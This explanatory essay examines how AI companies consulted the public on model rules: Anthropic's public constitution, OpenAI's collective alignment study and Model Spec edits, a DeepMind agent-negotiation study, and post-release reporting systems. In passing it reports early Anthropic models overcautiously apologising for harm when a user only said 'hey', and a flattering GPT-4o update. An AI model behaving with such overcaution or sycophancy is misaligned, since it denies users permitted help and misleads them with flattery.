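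On questions from American opinion surveys, the model with the public's constitution gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's answers. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the principles on impartiality. The participants probably did influence the model, but their request for impartiality made it agree less with their own political views.

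### What reached a released Claude

Anthropic trained those two models for research. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, released with Claude 3 in March 2024, reports one change to the company's released models in response to the public experiment. Anthropic added a principle that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were the same as in the constitution it had published in May 2023.

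This is good evidence of adoption, because Anthropic named the consultation as the principle's source and its earlier constitution had no specific focus on accessibility. But about half of the public's ideas were new to Anthropic, and it reported adding only this one. Participants' votes decided much of the research model's constitution, whereas Anthropic's staff chose which principle to carry over to Claude 3. They did not choose the emphasis on objectivity, which was one of the largest differences between the public's constitution and Anthropic's.

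Anthropic also wrote that the new disability principle had lowered stereotype bias. The experiment with the two small models cannot confirm that, because their constitutions differed in dozens of ways. A proper test would compare a version of Claude 3 trained with the principle to one trained without it.

Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026. In their acknowledgements, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, do not mention a public consultation.

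### OpenAI's exercise in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 27, 2025) describes a study that asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of rules. About a third of them lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants also scored OpenAI's grading criteria and added their own. Each person judged 5 to 20 prompts.

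The participants judged only answers and did not read the Model Spec. In earlier pilot studies, OpenAI had shown about 1,000 people both proposed rules and examples of behavior. Judging answers alone is easier than reading a long rulebook, and it shows people what a rule would mean in practice. But someone then has to work out which rule would produce the answers people preferred.

OpenAI first had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same four answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

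The company used these gaps to propose changes to the Spec in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model reviewed the disagreements and drafted changes. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the answers again using the new text, and the program kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. This method can handle many more judgments than a person could read, but it selects text by its effect on one model's rankings, and a person might interpret the same text differently.

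In the other method, a researcher read the participants' judgments and wrote proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each proposal. OpenAI found that the researcher could pick up subtleties that the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI then reviewed every proposal internally and could reject it. Reviewers also considered the company's safety policy, changes already planned for its products, and risks that a participant judging a single answer would have no reason to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority.

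### The proposals OpenAI adopted and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's results, quotes one change that OpenAI adopted and describes two proposals that it did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* quotes part of the same wording and reports that OpenAI declined two popular proposals.

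| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | The existing rule was open to interpretation |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

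The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Readers could have taken "general" to exclude a speech attacking a named politician. The new rule allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", including content about a specific politician, party or campaign. OpenAI clarified its rule but refused the larger change that many participants wanted.

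If ChatGPT already wrote speeches about named politicians, the new wording may not have changed its answers. An auditor with saved answers could check this by comparing ChatGPT's responses to requests for such speeches with its responses to requests for speeches about general issues, which the old wording clearly allowed.

According to OwnYourAI, the proposal on erotica matched what OpenAI had already said it intended to do. If the company later allowed erotica for adults, as the participants had asked, this would be weak evidence that they had influenced the decision.

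OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Spec, which it published 16 days later, on September 12. In the release note, OpenAI credits improvements to the consultation without saying which ones, though the clarification about political content was very probably among them. The notes for the revisions of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 mention neither tailored political content nor erotica for adults, so they don't show whether OpenAI reconsidered either proposal.

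Participants never checked the final proposals. Someone who gave the top rank to a fierce speech about a politician may have wanted models to write more such speeches, or may just have found it better written than the other three answers. OpenAI acknowledged that its interpretation might not match what participants meant. To find out, OpenAI would have had to ask them about both the proposed rule and the answers it would produce.

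### Why 80 percent agreement is not 80 percent influence

Suppose participants make 1,000 judgments and agree with OpenAI's existing Spec in 800. OpenAI wrote the Spec before consulting the participants, so the Spec would lead to the same answers in those 800 cases without their input. Adopting their preferences could make a difference in at most the other 200.

Suppose that OpenAI then adopts proposals that would settle 30 of the 200 in the participants' favor, and that its models learn to follow the new rules in 20 of those cases. The consultation's influence on the answers is:

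20 / 1,000 = 2 percent

In a hypothetical example, agreement rises from 80 to 82 percent. OpenAI has not published the numbers needed for a real estimate. Its August post describes edits to the text but reports no test of whether a deployed model's answers changed.

Even the 200 may be too many, because participants also disagree with each other. An average agreement of 80 percent could mean that people split 80 to 20 in favor of the Spec's answer on every prompt, in which case following the majority would change nothing. It could also mean that everyone agreed with the Spec on 80 percent of the prompts and disagreed with it on the rest, in which case following the majority could change all 200 judgments. OpenAI said it had focused on preferences shared across participants, which makes sense if it could set only one default, but a published breakdown by prompt would show how much participants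 could have changed the Spec.

The 80 percent figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If OpenAI counted how often a participant and GPT-5 Thinking preferred the same answer in a pair, random rankings would agree 50 percent of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so 80 percent agreement would mean they disagreed on about one pair per prompt. GPT-5 Thinking had learned from human preferences during its training, so it might have agreed with participants fairly often without reading the Spec. OpenAI could have measured this by asking it to rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement had still been 75 percent, the Spec would have accounted for only 5 percentage points.

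Participants who agree with an existing rule can still have influence if their support stops a company from removing it. OpenAI mentions no case of this, but the possibility is one reason to record what the company planned before a consultation as well as what it changed afterward.

### Better ways to ask

OpenAI's researchers have since tried to learn more directly why people prefer an answer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with grading criteria from participants. Scores based on these criteria could predict rankings not used to produce them, and showed differences in behavior between models in the GPT-5 family. A company could use such criteria to explain a proposed rule in terms participants chose, instead of guessing at their reasons. The dataset measures preferences but does not by itself show that any deployed model changed.

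People also tend to agree on general principles but disagree when they have to choose between them. Huang and colleagues found fairly little polarization among the statements on Polis, but they left conflicts between the principles for the model to resolve. Participants who all want a model to be honest and kind could still disagree about what it should say to someone who sings badly.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had a similar problem when testing AI agents that interview people and then negotiate on their behalf. In 1,000 trials with simulated people, the agents wrote policies for groups of AI systems working together. They agreed at the earliest possible point every time, and the resulting general statements easily satisfied the simulated people. The researchers therefore switched the task to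 dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another.

They then gave the budget task to 746 real people, each of whom tried three methods. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed the person and joined the discussion for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the budget itself. Most people preferred to take part themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness.

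Satisfaction with a process is not influence over its result, and the researchers measured the two separately. For each simulated person, they compared the budget that person wanted with the one the group adopted. Someone might want to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, for instance, while the group gives each priority 25 percent. The similarity is:

100 − ½ × (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) = 80 points

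This score measures agreement, but Anthis and colleagues also measured how the agents' instructions affected the outcome by randomly varying those instructions in 5,947 discussions. People got budgets closer to what they wanted if their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents based on Claude also had more influence than those based on four other companies' models.

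A company that consulted the public this way could unintentionally give some people more influence than others just by letting them choose their own agents or write their own instructions. It would need to publish those choices, as Anthropic did for its Polis experiment. Participants in the DeepMind study were dividing a budget for an experiment, so their preferences could not directly change a deployed model.

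### The charge of tokenism

Critics can fairly ask whether such exercises give the public any power. Beltoft and colleagues discuss Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale, the ladder of citizen participation. At the lowest level, nonparticipation, officials stage a process to make decisions they have already taken look legitimate. At the next level, tokenism, officials inform or consult citizens but can ignore what they hear. At the highest level, citizens have real power because they share decisions, receive authority over some of them or control the whole process.

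OpenAI's exercise was consultation, which Arnstein classes as a form of tokenism. Participants chose neither the prompts nor the method for turning their rankings into rules, and OpenAI's reviewers could refuse any proposal. Anthropic's experiment is harder to classify because participants had some real power over the research model but none over Claude 3. The research model had to follow a constitution made from the statements that won enough votes, whereas Anthropic could choose how many of the participants' principles to use for Claude 3.

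Beltoft and colleagues do not consider consultation illegitimate, but they want organizers to specify how much power participants will have. They also warn of "participation washing", in which an organization invites people to contribute and then ignores them. A company could do this even with a large, representative sample and excellent questions, so a good survey is not evidence that the company used the results.

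One defense of small pilots is that researchers need them to find out which methods work. Anthropic learned that its training questions did not suit the public's constitution. Its first models also apologized for harmful behavior when a user had only said "hey", because the training gave too much weight to harmlessness. It would have been reckless to promise the public control over Claude before finding such problems. But this defense weakens with every pilot if companies never give participants a binding vote.

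A stronger defense is that a published consultation shows which public preferences a company refused to adopt, which OpenAI's release notes usually don't. Outsiders could learn from this one that many participants wanted tailored political content and that OpenAI had refused because of the risk of manipulation. They can dispute that reason and examine the participants' judgments, which OpenAI released. Huang and colleagues also published their data and code, so anyone can work out which rules would have passed with a lower cutoff.

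Giving citizens more power also creates the risk that some will try to sabotage the rules. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a process in which 1,000 citizens propose rules and a committee of 50 votes on them. Developers held half of the committee's seats, and randomly chosen citizens held the rest. Some citizens were malicious and proposed harmful rules. As long as they made up no more than 55 percent of the citizens, at least 90 percent of the adopted rules were harmless in at least 95 percent of the simulations.

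When developers held three-quarters of the committee's seats, the simulated rules stayed almost entirely harmless even if every citizen was malicious. The researchers assumed that no developer was malicious, and they acknowledge that this arrangement reduces citizens' power. A proposal needed half of the committee's votes, so honest citizens could not pass a rule that the developers opposed, even if they all agreed. The simulation therefore shows how developers could protect the rules from the public, but not how citizens could stop developers from shaping the rules to serve their own interests.

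### Public reports after release

A survey before release can cover only the problems that its organizers or participants think of. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system through which people could report bad experiences with a deployed AI product. The proposal is modeled partly on the US system for reporting possible vaccine side effects. A single report proves little there, but an unusual number of similar reports can lead officials to investigate.

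Users did something similar on social media when they exposed the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. That problem affected many people and produced funny screenshots. A fault that affects only patients who take a particular drug might never get as much attention, even if it is more dangerous.

In a hypothetical example, people normally send five reports a week about wrong drug doses, and 14 arrive in the week after an update. If the reports are independent, chance would produce 14 or more only about once in 1,400 weeks. But an administrator who tracked 1,000 topics like this would see about seven false alarms every ten weeks, and an organized campaign could deliberately produce the same rise. Auditors could therefore use the reports to decide where to run a controlled test, but not as a substitute for one.

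Unlike a complaints form, the proposal links particular patterns of reports to a response. The researchers suggest, for example, that widespread reports of dangerous flattery by ChatGPT could lead OpenAI to restore an earlier model and examine why its tests had failed. If a company published that condition in advance, users would have more power than in an ordinary consultation, because the company would have to act or openly break its promise. A dated, public record of reports would also help researchers judge whether a later change was a response to them.

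The system's power and independence would depend on who ran it. OpenAI could change ChatGPT itself, but it would also have an interest in how serious the reports appeared. A hospital could collect reports about an AI tool that writes doctors' notes, warn its staff and press the developer for a correction. A government agency or nonprofit would be more independent, but might only be able to investigate and publish its findings. As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.
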